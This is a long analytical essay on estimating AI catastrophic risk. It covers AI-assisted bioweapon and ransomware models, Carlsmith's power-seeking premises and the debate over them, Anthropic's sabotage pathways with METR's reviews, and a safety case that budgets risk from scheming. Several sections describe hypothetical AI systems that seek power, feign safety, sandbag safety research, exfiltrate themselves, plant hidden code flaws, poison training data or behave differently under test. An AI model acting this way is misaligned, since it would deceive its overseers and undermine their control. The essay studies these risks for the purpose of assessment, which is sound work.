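The evidence for the six factors is very uneven. Official statistics give a good estimate of how many people have a science degree, but *R*, the share of people who would try, is close to a guess. Righetti estimates it in several ways. Past cases of people seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science and engineering graduates a year. Known attempts to assassinate American presidents come to about 0.1 per million people. He settles on 0.03 for graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

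Public records may miss most attempts. They contain about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years, while some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year have such intentions. If *R* were ten times higher in every group, the risk without AI would be 1.6% a year, which is more than the model gives with AI. The increase would still be sevenfold, but there would be ten times as many deaths.

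Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose, because twenty years without an attack would rule out only rates above about 14% a year with 95% confidence, which is well above Righetti's baseline of less than 1%.

Righetti estimates *E* by multiplying a 40% chance that any known virus would work, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right one and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He withholds much of the reasoning because it could help an attacker, and offers to share more with some decision makers. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that most readers have to take *E*, one of the six factors, largely on trust.

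Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. They read a draft, spent about five hours each entering their own values, and could overrule the model's result. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's figures. Some of this agreement may be due to anchoring, since they had already seen his numbers. Individual answers varied so much that in several cases two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. Their uncertainty also grew along the chain, with the typical range covering a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

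In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) ask the same question about cybercrime, namely what tests of an AI system's abilities imply about the harm it could do. They model self-spreading programs that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers such an attack, which would be rare but could do enormous damage.

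### Asking for the total, and measuring one part

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts estimated the overall risk directly. With AI, the median expert's estimate rose fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, compared with sevenfold for Righetti and sixfold for his reviewers. The three results are similar but not independent, because Righetti used answers from the survey in his model, and the institute recommended his five superforecasters based on their good answers to it. The estimates also concern different events, since the survey includes attackers Righetti leaves out and has a higher death threshold (100,000 instead of 10,000).

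The same survey included questions about parts of the problem, and the answers do not fit the total. Righetti summarises the estimates of how many biology PhDs would try as 1 to 100 per million a year. Combining even the lowest of these with his other factors gives

150,000 × 20% × 67% × 1 per million × 20% = 0.4% a year

This already exceeds the survey's 0.3% for all human-caused epidemics, although it counts only PhDs acting alone. At 100 per million, the figure would be an absurd 40%. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and treats their answers as an upper limit. An assessor who multiplied the survey's answers would have got a far higher risk than the respondents estimated directly. For a quantity this unfamiliar, the direct estimate looks more trustworthy than the product.

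A randomised trial can replace one of the guesses with a measurement. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks related to producing viruses. Some could use leading AI models with safety filters switched off, while the others had only the internet. Access to the models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks.

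This result should lower an estimate like Righetti's. Suppose each group had about 76 people and his figures are right, so 1% succeed without AI and 11% with a system that has crossed his threshold. A standard statistical test would then find a significant difference about two times in three. Someone who gave the models of mid-2025 a 50% chance of having crossed the threshold should lower that to about 25% after the trial. If we weight Righetti's two results by these chances and ignore his separate condition about planning, the chance of an epidemic falls from 0.6% to just under 0.4% a year.

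This calculation treats the trial as the one Righetti described, but the actual trial was a month shorter and had different participants and tasks. The models it used are also now well over a year old, and newer systems are much more capable. The result still matters for how assessors interpret test scores. Righetti notes that AI systems had been improving quickly on written biology tests, some of which compare them with experts. The trial is a reason to doubt that a high score on such a test translates directly into more novices succeeding in the lab. The forecasters in the survey had to judge whether it does without any such evidence.

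### The detailed model against the simple one

The ransomware model's 90% range spans a factor of 200, and the range in Righetti's biological model spans about 240. The ranges are this similar even though the ransomware model has more parts and more data, and covers a crime that happens every day. This is probably partly because Righetti's range is too narrow, given how much his reviewers disagreed. But the records that make the ransomware model credible mostly concern attacks without AI. Once the team adds AI, that model also depends on judgements, in this case about how criminals would use a system they do not have yet.

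The detailed ransomware model is more credible in ways that the range does not capture. Assessors can compare its baseline with next year's ransom payments and correct whichever factor was wrong, while the biological model may go decades without an event to test it. The ransomware model is also more useful to defenders. If a company halves the chance that a malicious program runs, it halves the expected losses from this attack, and the model shows which other stages would give a similar gain. Righetti's biological model can represent a safeguard only through a broad factor. For instance, better screening of synthetic DNA orders would lower *O*, but someone would have to estimate by how much.

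The simple model is more tractable, but by less than the number of factors suggests. Righetti paid his reviewers about $8,000 in total for their views on a baseline and two AI scenarios. SaferAI's eight-week human panel cost about $10,000 for one type of attack, but SaferAI can reuse the panel's answers for new AI systems. Righetti's model needs a new judgement for any result he did not define, unless the result comes from a trial that measures *L* directly.

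Readers can also understand the simple model more quickly. An online version lets anyone replace Righetti's values with their own, so someone who thinks attackers are ten times rarer can see how the result changes in a minute. To dispute the ransomware total, a reader has to work through pages of reasons for each factor, and then a language model's answers about what AI adds.

More detail would probably not improve the biological model for now. Dividing *R* into motives, opportunities and decisions would replace one guess with several, and the survey shows that experts' answers to such questions can combine badly. Repeated trials with newer AI systems would help more, because they measure a factor that AI changes directly. For ransomware, the most useful next step may be to ask human experts about some of the other eight scenarios. Only one scenario has been estimated by both humans and a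 language model, and the tenfold disagreement there is larger than most of the differences that a finer set of stages could reveal.

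## Loss of control, where there is no baseline

People lose control of an AI system when it pursues goals nobody intended and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. This risk is the hardest to break into parts. Righetti had no man-made epidemic to study, but he could count science graduates and look up how deadly natural pandemics had been. Someone estimating the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity has no past cases to study and little related data to use instead.

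Loss of control also has no baseline of harm, because it can't happen without AI, so the assessor has to estimate the whole risk. In SaferAI's ransomware model, by contrast, gangs do about $100 million of damage a year to small companies without AI, so the assessor only has to estimate what AI adds.

Another difficulty is that the system may choose its own route to harm. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Suppose three routes are open to a system, which would work 1%, 2% and 10% of the time. A system that picks at random succeeds 4.3% of the time, and one that can tell which route is best succeeds 10% of the time. If the developer improves safeguards until the best route works only 1% of the time, the random system's success rate falls to 1.3%, but the other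 system switches to the 2% route. The assessor therefore needs to know how well the system understands its situation, which is very uncertain.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to put numbers on this risk is in a report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with more power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system like this with the wrong goals would often have a reason to seek it.

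Carlsmith splits the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
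| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what civilisation could become | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is his forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute their own. The 20% chance that premise 2 is false mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools can do the work without planning or an understanding of power.

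Carlsmith found premise 3 harder to judge. Developers choose systems by how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals, so he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and training strongly against power-seeking might achieve that. A system could pretend to be safer than it is, though he isn't sure how common this would be, especially as developers will be looking out for it.

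He thinks serious failures become much more likely if premise 3 is true, because some developers will be tempted to deploy flawed systems. He still leaves a 35% chance that people react to smaller incidents in time or that the systems are too limited to do so much damage. He gives premise 5 only 40% because $1 trillion in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control.

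Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. His low and high values for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises there, but premise 5 may be part of the reason. In his replies to a critic, he was considering a higher figure for it, because a system able to do $1 trillion of damage might often be able to disempower humanity as well. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the total to 10.3%.

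The first two premises have also become more likely since 2021, as AI systems have improved and companies have begun to use them as agents. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives an overall probability of 9.9%. This assumes that progress is irrelevant to the other four premises, which is doubtful. For example, faster progress might leave less time to learn how to control the systems, which would raise the probability of premise 3.

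Each premise could cover many different scenarios. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the argument as related claims for which researchers can look for evidence now. One is that some AI systems will be able to identify themselves as AI systems and distinguish training from use. Tests can show whether a given model has these abilities, but not how a future model would use them.

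### The multiple-stage fallacy

If ten steps have a 90% chance each, the chance that all of them happen is 35%. At 80% each, it is 11%. Few people could defend a choice between 80% and 90% for a step nobody has ever observed, yet the choice changes the result threefold. For the overall chance to be 90%, each step would need a probability of about 99%, and people hesitate to be that confident about the future. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem the multiple-stage fallacy.

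Carlsmith discusses three ways that splitting his argument into many premises could make his estimate too low. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they give the later ones probabilities that are too low. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. And the conclusion might be true even if some of the premises are false. He adds that a short argument can make an estimate too high, because it can hide how many things have to happen.

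Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of AI catastrophe, thinks the fallacy explains most of Carlsmith's result. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step something like 50%. With *n* steps, the total is then

(1/2)ⁿ

or 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures.

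Carlsmith had already tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, almost the same as with six. If using more premises had lowered his answer, the shorter version should have given a higher total. But he was used to his six premises by then and had tried to keep his figures consistent, so this is a weak test. Soares's own estimates came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the gap as a sign that even he had not fully avoided the fallacy.

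The three-premise version also shows where the two men disagree.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| The unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

Carlsmith and Soares hardly differ about when the technology will arrive. Most of the 17-fold gap comes from the third premise, where Soares expects few warning incidents with damage on the scale of $1 trillion and doubts that governments would learn from one. He points to how little, in his view, the world did about dangerous virus research after Covid-19. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people would provoke research bans and threats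 of war. Comparing only their totals, 5% and 77%, would not have shown where they disagree.

Soares's remedy for the fallacy is to make the later probabilities more extreme. If the first few stages of a predicted disaster have happened, the reasoning that predicted them is probably right about the rest. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and greatly underestimated Trump's chances. If Trump cleared the early stages because he was a very effective campaigner, he was far more likely to clear the others. Similarly, an attacker skilled enough to complete the early steps of an attack is more likely to complete the later ones.

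Carlsmith answers that a good argument should make such a shared cause a separate premise. For Trump, the first question would be how likely he is to be an effective campaigner. For AI, possible shared causes include very rapid progress and a general failure of governments to cope. But Carlsmith doubts that one cause links everything. For instance, how hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with when powerful systems arrive. He also thinks some claims deserve a low probability because they require many separate things to happen, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack. An assessor has to judge how many separate uncertainties a claim contains, because no rule about the number of steps can determine this.

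### One path to catastrophe or many

Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as a narrow target. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022, posted as So8res), he argues that most possible futures with artificial general intelligence end in ruin. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%.

Leaving out routes to catastrophe can make an estimate much too low. If there are four independent routes with a 5% chance each, the total is 18.5%. Carlsmith's argument covers many routes at once, because its premises are milestones that very different scenarios have to pass. A system that gains power by breaking into computers and one that gains it through persuasion both count towards premises 4 and 5. He leaves out the routes in which a premise is false and catastrophe happens anyway, for example when someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity,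 without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these.

Soares suggests checking the result by breaking down survival in the same way. For illustration, he supposes that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Assigning these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith had also restated his own argument in terms of survival, but his version made survival likely because humanity would be safe if any one of his six premises failed. Catastrophe can therefore look improbable or almost certain depending on which outcome is assumed to require every condition to hold.

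Carlsmith replied that the survival argument depends on whether humanity really needs all three conditions. Suppose it would still have a 40% chance of surviving if at least one were missing. The total is then

22.5% + (77.5% × 40%) = 53.5%

The 40% affects the answer more than any of the three original figures, but a version that lists only the three conditions leaves it out. Carlsmith's own argument also leaves out a term, the chance of catastrophe if one of his premises is false.

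Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's argument and give their own probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns the argument into an interactive model, reports a median of 9.15% and large differences between reviewers. A few reviewers left answers out because they were reluctant to accept how he had divided the problem, so a median of the remaining answers can't represent their view.

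Some people doubt the total without finding a flaw in any premise. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an exercise in which superforecasters and AI safety specialists agreed on many predictions about future AI but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. The superforecasters seemed to distrust this kind of argument. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. His scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discusses it with already worry about AI.

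The interactive model lets users set a weight for such general considerations alongside the six premises. For example, someone might estimate the risk at 5% from the premises and 1% from the record of similar predictions. If they trust the premises three times as much, a simple weighted average gives 4%. The weights make the doubt explicit, but there is no data to calculate them from.

### Adding time to the model

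Froolow, a modeller with a background in health economics, thought the debate focused too much on the probabilities and too little on the structure of the model. Carlsmith's argument works like six weighted coin flips, with a catastrophe if all six go badly. It doesn't represent whether the catastrophe comes before or after researchers find a way to make AI safe.

Froolow rebuilt the argument as a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, and some other disaster, such as a pandemic or a totalitarian world government. He took the probabilities and the time each step would take from a survey of people interested in AI risk, ran the race thousands of times, and recorded which outcome came first. Accounting for time reduced the risk from 9.8% to 6.7%, because in just under a third of the runs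 that would have ended in an AI catastrophe, one of the other outcomes came first.

The starting figure is higher than Carlsmith's 5% partly because Froolow assumed that advanced AI will arrive before 2070. He models a solution to alignment as a single discovery that removes the danger completely, which he admits is probably unrealistic. If progress is gradual, or some developers ignore the solution, the reduction should be smaller.

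The model may also count the chance of a solution twice. People who gave a low probability of catastrophe in the survey may have done so because they expected researchers to solve the problem in time. Subtracting the runs in which researchers win the race would then reduce the risk a second time. To avoid this, the survey would have to ask how likely a catastrophe is if nobody finds a solution in time.

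Froolow's result is therefore better evidence that a model's structure affects the estimate than that the risk is 6.7%. He changed one assumption that earlier discussions had mostly left unchanged, and the estimate fell by a third. Other changes could raise it. For example, a model in which developers release a new and more powerful system every year would include many chances for a catastrophe.

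### Pathways in developers' risk reports

A developer deciding whether to release a model next month can do little with a probability for 2070, because it needs to know what that model could do where people will use it. SaferAI's cyber method does not transfer easily to this question, because it requires a baseline, records of past attacks and a test score that experts can link to each step. Jakub Kryś says that SaferAI is taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control. He agreed with a critic that this risk is unlike nuclear safety, where analysts can rely much more on a model of the parts.

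Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed examples of a qualitative approach, beginning with a pilot report on sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model (Anthropic, 2025). According to a review by METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, the report covers "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". This includes actions that do little damage themselves but make a later disaster more likely.

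The pilot divided this risk into nine pathways. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has eight, which fall roughly into pairs:

- holding back effort across safety research, or sabotaging particular pieces of it
- leaving hidden weaknesses in code for future models to use, or corrupting the data used to train them
- copying itself out of the company and operating alone, or running inside the company without permission
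- sabotaging research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments

A further heading, "Other pathways", serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's category for unlisted scenarios. Anthropic uses the same eight pathways and extra heading in a risk report that also covers other dangers.

The reports combine these pathways with evidence that applies to several of them at once. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes the threat and the pathways, then presents evidence such as experience with earlier models, checks on the training process, and tests of whether the model can keep secrets. The report on Opus 4.6 describes the company's safeguards, then assesses each pathway and gives an overall judgement in words, which NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports as "very low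 but not negligible".

Dividing the risk into pathways helps because the same evidence can be much more reassuring about one pathway than another. Anthropic judged that its evidence on Opus 4 was strongly reassuring about pathways that require a long series of reliable, undetected actions, and less so about others. A model that often makes mistakes is unlikely to complete a long secret plan, but its mistakes are less likely to prevent harm that takes only one short action.

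The pathways also share causes, so an assessor who did use numbers could not treat them as independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has harmful goals and that, if it does, each of the eight pathways has a separate 20% chance of leading to disaster. Each pathway then has an overall chance of 0.2%, and combining the eight as if they were independent gives 1.6%. The true figure is 0.8%, and it could not exceed 1% however many pathways the assessor added. Evidence about the model's goals therefore matters more than a longer list of pathways, but if that evidence is falsely reassuring, the assessor will underestimate every pathway at once.

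### What METR's reviews found

METR agreed with the pilot report that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. METR relied on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited capabilities, though one disagreement with the report slightly reduced its confidence. It also recommended more tests and better tracking of incidents.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report was more critical of the reasoning. It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but questioned the strength of the reasoning and analysis in several places (METR, 2026). A reader can accept all the evidence about a model and still doubt that it justifies calling the risk "very low". If an assessor reaches a verdict by judgement, a critic has to reconstruct the argument before checking it, whereas a critic of a product of probabilities can at least redo the multiplication. METR had help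 with this that ordinary readers don't have, because Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of a different danger, the automation of AI research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion of "very low" risk based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic's conclusion may have been right, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model before such evidence exists.

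Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its next risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Like the broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use, these ratings show the direction of the change but not its size, and the evidence may not support anything more precise.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies. The assessment involves more companies than Anthropic's own reports but covers fewer pathways. It concentrates on rogue deployments, which resemble one of Anthropic's eight pathways.

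### Dividing a claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. People writing one start with the claim they need to prove and divide it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. They can set a maximum total risk first and divide it among the parts as a budget, whereas Carlsmith estimated the parts and calculated the total from them.

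Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted one for an imaginary company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write their software. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. They define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They then divide the 1 in 10,000 among the possible causes of harm.

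| Cause of harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims | 1 in 40,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 10,000 |

The three allowances add up to the total, even if the causes are linked, as long as every possible harm is assigned to one cause. Some harms are hard to assign, such as one caused by both a malicious employee and a scheming agent. Barrett and colleagues assign these to the dominant cause but have not yet tested that rule on mixed cases. They also leave malice and mistakes to other safety cases, so three quarters of the total allowance depends on arguments made elsewhere.

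The argument about scheming that affects the robots' software consists of three claims: the agent lacks the ability to scheme successfully, physical limits on the robots would prevent harm even if bad code reached them, and the company's checks would catch harmful code before it entered the product.

Splitting the claim makes it easier to test. To show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that a harm has less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of happening in three months, the company would need about 120,000 three-month periods without that harm. Suppose the agent makes one serious attempt to cause harm per period, and the physical limits and the code checks each fail once in 200 attempts. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in 40,000 attempts. Supporting the 1 in 200 rate would take about 600 tests of each safeguard without a failure, which is a realistic number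 to run.

But this reduction in testing depends on the two layers failing independently. If some common weakness made both fail together once in 1,000 attempts, the risk would be at least 40 times the target, and 600 tests of each layer could easily miss it. Barrett and colleagues recognise this problem within the code checks, where their argument requires that no two parts fail for the same reason. The tests would also have to be as demanding as a real attempt by the agent, which is hard to establish when the agent may behave differently if it recognises a test.

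The draft is far from proving its claim. Barrett and colleagues state that the figure of 1 in 40,000 still needs justification, and most of the evidence for the second and third legs does not exist yet. They expect to remove the first leg, which relies on an earlier safety case by Google DeepMind. They found that the tests in that safety case gave only weak support for the claim that the model could not scheme. They also expect that, as AI improves, arguments based on a model's inability will no longer work for the most capable systems.

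The draft also assigns its entire allowance of 1 in 40,000 for all scheming to harm through the robots' software, which leaves nothing for harm the agent does directly to the company's own systems. An even split would give each route 1 in 80,000, and the physical limits and code checks would have to be correspondingly more reliable.

The imaginary company first asked whether it could deploy the agent. After working through the claims, Barrett and colleagues concluded that the company could not support that decision, so they replaced it with the smaller question of whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the missing evidence. They also limited the agent to the product development team and added the robots' physical limits to the system under assessment.

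## Checking the estimate and deciding what it can be used for

No AI catastrophe has happened, and records of near misses are poor, so nobody can check a model of one against past events the way an insurer can check a model of flood damage against decades of floods. Jackson and colleagues describe the dilemma that nobody can show a model is valid without comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid.

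Years without a disaster are weak evidence about whether a risk estimate is right. At the rates in Righetti's model of biological attack, a decade with no epidemic would be 98% likely without AI and 89% likely with it, so observing one would hardly help anyone choose between the two rates. If a government had tightened the screening of DNA orders because of the estimate, the screening might also explain the lack of epidemics.

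The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how much validation is enough. They suggested partial checks, which can find particular faults in a model but do not show that its overall risk estimate is right.

### Changing the inputs

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the result changes when an input changes. The simplest kind varies one factor across its plausible range and holds the others fixed. The table shows this for four factors in SaferAI's model of ransomware without AI, using SaferAI's own ranges. The most likely values in that model multiply to $104 million a year.

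| Factor | Most likely value | Plausible range | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | $10 million to $417 million |
| Running the malicious program | 50% | 20% to 90% | $42 million to $188 million |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% | $37 million to $134 million |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75% to 95% | $87 million to $110 million |

A team with a spare week should spend it on counting gangs. Even a perfect estimate for collecting data would barely narrow the total.

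Varying one factor at a time understates the uncertainty if several estimates are wrong in the same direction. The total is $15 million with the second and third factors both at the bottom of their ranges, and $241 million with both at the top. Assessors should also vary the model's structure. In the earlier example of a five-step attack, allowing for differences in attackers' skill raised the chance of success from 3% to nearly 30%, while making any one step certain would only have doubled it.

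This check depends on the ranges, which often come from the same people as the estimates. If those people are overconfident about a factor, their range for it will be too narrow, and the factor will look less important than it is. The check also misses any route that nobody included, because there is no range to vary.

Assessors can also check whether the factors keep the same order of importance when the inputs change. With nine experts, for example, they could recalculate the ranking nine times, leaving out a different expert each time. If the same factor always comes first, its position does not depend on any one expert. Jackson and colleagues consider a stable ranking a sign that a model is internally coherent, which is a weaker claim than saying it matches the real world.

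In SaferAI's ransomware results, the chance of success ranks above the number of gangs at both levels of AI ability, but the language model's estimates differ from the human experts' on which stage of the attack AI helps most.

Murray and colleagues ran a related check on the language model they use as an estimator. They varied the attacker's skill and the strength of the target's defences, and the estimates responded sensibly. This check could reveal an estimator whose estimates don't depend on the scenario, but an estimator whose estimates were all three times too high could still pass.

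### Comparing parts of the model with evidence

A controlled trial can test a single factor. Suppose a model predicts that an AI system will raise novices' success at a hacking task from 10% to 30%. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 12 succeed without the system and 14 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −7 to +11 percentage points, so the predicted gain of 20 points is very unlikely to be right for these participants and this task. The trial would not show how many novices would attempt a real crime, or how much damage they would do.

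Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the trial with the model's estimate before adding the trial's data to the model, because afterwards the two will agree partly because the estimate uses that data. Murray and colleagues hope to register their predictions before such trials begin, which would also prevent them from choosing a favourable interpretation later.

A trial can also leave a conditional estimate untested. The randomised biology trial suggests that mid-2025 models had not crossed a threshold like Righetti's, but it provides little evidence about whether his estimate would be right for a model that had.

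Backtesting compares a model's results with past incidents. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly figures compiled by a consistent method then show no rise, that is strong evidence against the model. The team should then review its estimates and the variables it included.

Smaller effects are much harder to detect. SaferAI's most likely values imply that the AI of late 2025 raises ransomware losses 2.4-fold. But the recovery cost in the survey behind the estimate fell from $1.5 million one year to $650,000 the next, a drop nearly large enough to hide that increase. It would be better to test a factor that can be measured more directly from records. One of SaferAI's models predicts that attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI systems can solve BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect security firms to be able to detect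 that rise.

Even a visible rise might have another cause, since AI systems and criminals' methods are changing at the same time. Murray and colleagues advise anyone making this comparison to record what the best downloadable and best closed models can do at each date, because criminals can use the two in different ways. Assessors also need data that they did not use to build the risk model. SaferAI estimated how often gangs attack partly from the number of known victims, so checking the risk model's predicted number of victims against that same count would be partly circular.

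### Asking a second team

A second team could build its own model of the same scenario without seeing the first. If both teams get about $100 million, the result probably does not depend on one team's choice of structure. If one gets $100 million and the other $1 billion, they can swap parts between the models one at a time to find the source of the difference. The teams should agree beforehand on what they are estimating, since Jackson and colleagues warn that results from different kinds of model can be hard to compare.

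This is the most thorough check and probably the most expensive. A cheaper option is to keep the structure and get the numbers from new experts, or to keep the experts and have someone else draw the structure. Murray and colleagues caution that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

The second team also needs to be free to disagree. Participants in the workshop thought that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit its model. Some suggested that developers should build the basic risk models and outside evaluators should challenge those models with independent information.

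### Three false numbers

Reviewers can also check the individual estimates, if they can spot bad ones. In SaferAI's test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, and one reviewer objected to all three. The table gives his responses.

| Step | Original | False value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the malicious program | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
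| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

His three objections all pointed towards the original figures, but two were mild. He also knew that the scenario might contain false values, which would make most people more suspicious than usual. Murray and colleagues do not report what he thought of the other nine probabilities. If he tended to question half the figures he saw, true or false, he would have had a one-in-eight chance of objecting to all three false ones.

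Even if he genuinely caught all three errors, three successes are too few to show that he is reliable. A reviewer who notices only 37% of errors would catch three out of three about one time in 20. A more informative test would use perhaps ten reviewers and errors of different sizes, and would count how often the reviewers objected to figures that nobody had changed.

The test does illustrate why reviewers should see the parts. Two of the three false values were too high and one was too low, so together they would have cut the attack's estimated chance of success by only 39%. A reviewer who saw only the total might not have noticed that one input was less than a third of what it should have been.

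Agreement with the original figures would not prove them right either. The team had noted that its sources for all three were weak, so the reviewer and the team may have shared a professional impression.

### Keeping the estimate up to date

A reasonable estimate can later become wrong without anyone noticing. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each factor, the evidence for them, and how confident the team is. A record for the ransomware model might include these entries, in which the warning signs are invented examples.

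| Assumption | Evidence | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of gangs both steal and lock data | Sources that range from 30% to 96% | More gangs stop locking data |
| A gang makes about 200 attempts a year | Working time per attack | Gangs use AI agents to run many attacks at once |
| Tests show the AI system's full ability | Benchmark scores | Better instructions raise the same system's score |
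| Defences stay as they are | None, a simplification | Insurers start to require stronger protection |

Someone then has to watch for these signs in sources such as threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how people use AI systems. Normally only the developer has the logs, so an outside team would need an agreement to see them.

The workshop participants did not settle how often to update a model, but generally thought that new evidence should trigger an update regardless of schedule. The amount of work depends on what has changed. When a more capable AI system comes out, the assessor may only need to run the benchmarks and read new values from the experts' existing table. If an assumption fails, the assessor must re-estimate at least one factor. A new kind of attack may require a new scenario, because changing the old numbers would not represent it.

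A yearly review is too slow on its own. The best published score on Cybench more than doubled within 2025, so a team that updated its estimates early that year and waited for the next review would have missed most of the change. A fixed review date is still useful in case nobody notices an event that should trigger an update.

### What each use requires

An estimate can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. To choose between safeguards, a company only needs to know which prevents more harm. Suppose one safeguard halves the chance that a malicious program runs, and another reduces the number of gangs by a fifth. In a model that multiplies its factors, the first prevents more harm whether the true total is $20 million or $2 billion.

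Missing scenarios can reverse even this ranking. Suppose the model covers $100 million of harm, and attacks outside it cause another $400 million. The first safeguard halves the harm covered by the model but has no effect on the other attacks, so it prevents $50 million of harm. The second reduces both kinds of harm by a fifth, so it prevents $100 million. A stable ranking inside the model is therefore enough only if the safeguards have similar effects outside it.

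Comparing the total with a limit is more demanding, because a total that covers only some scenarios is a lower bound on the risk. Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to add at most $10 billion of cybercrime a year. If the scenarios in the model add $12 billion, and the estimates are sound, the system is over the limit whatever the model leaves out. If they add $3 billion, the system could still be over the limit, because the missing scenarios might add another $8 billion.

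An incomplete model can therefore show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. To show that, the assessor needs an upper bound on the whole risk. A cautious figure from the top of the simulated range accounts only for uncertainty about the listed scenarios. For example, the top of SaferAI's range for ransomware against small companies still leaves out the harm from every other crime.

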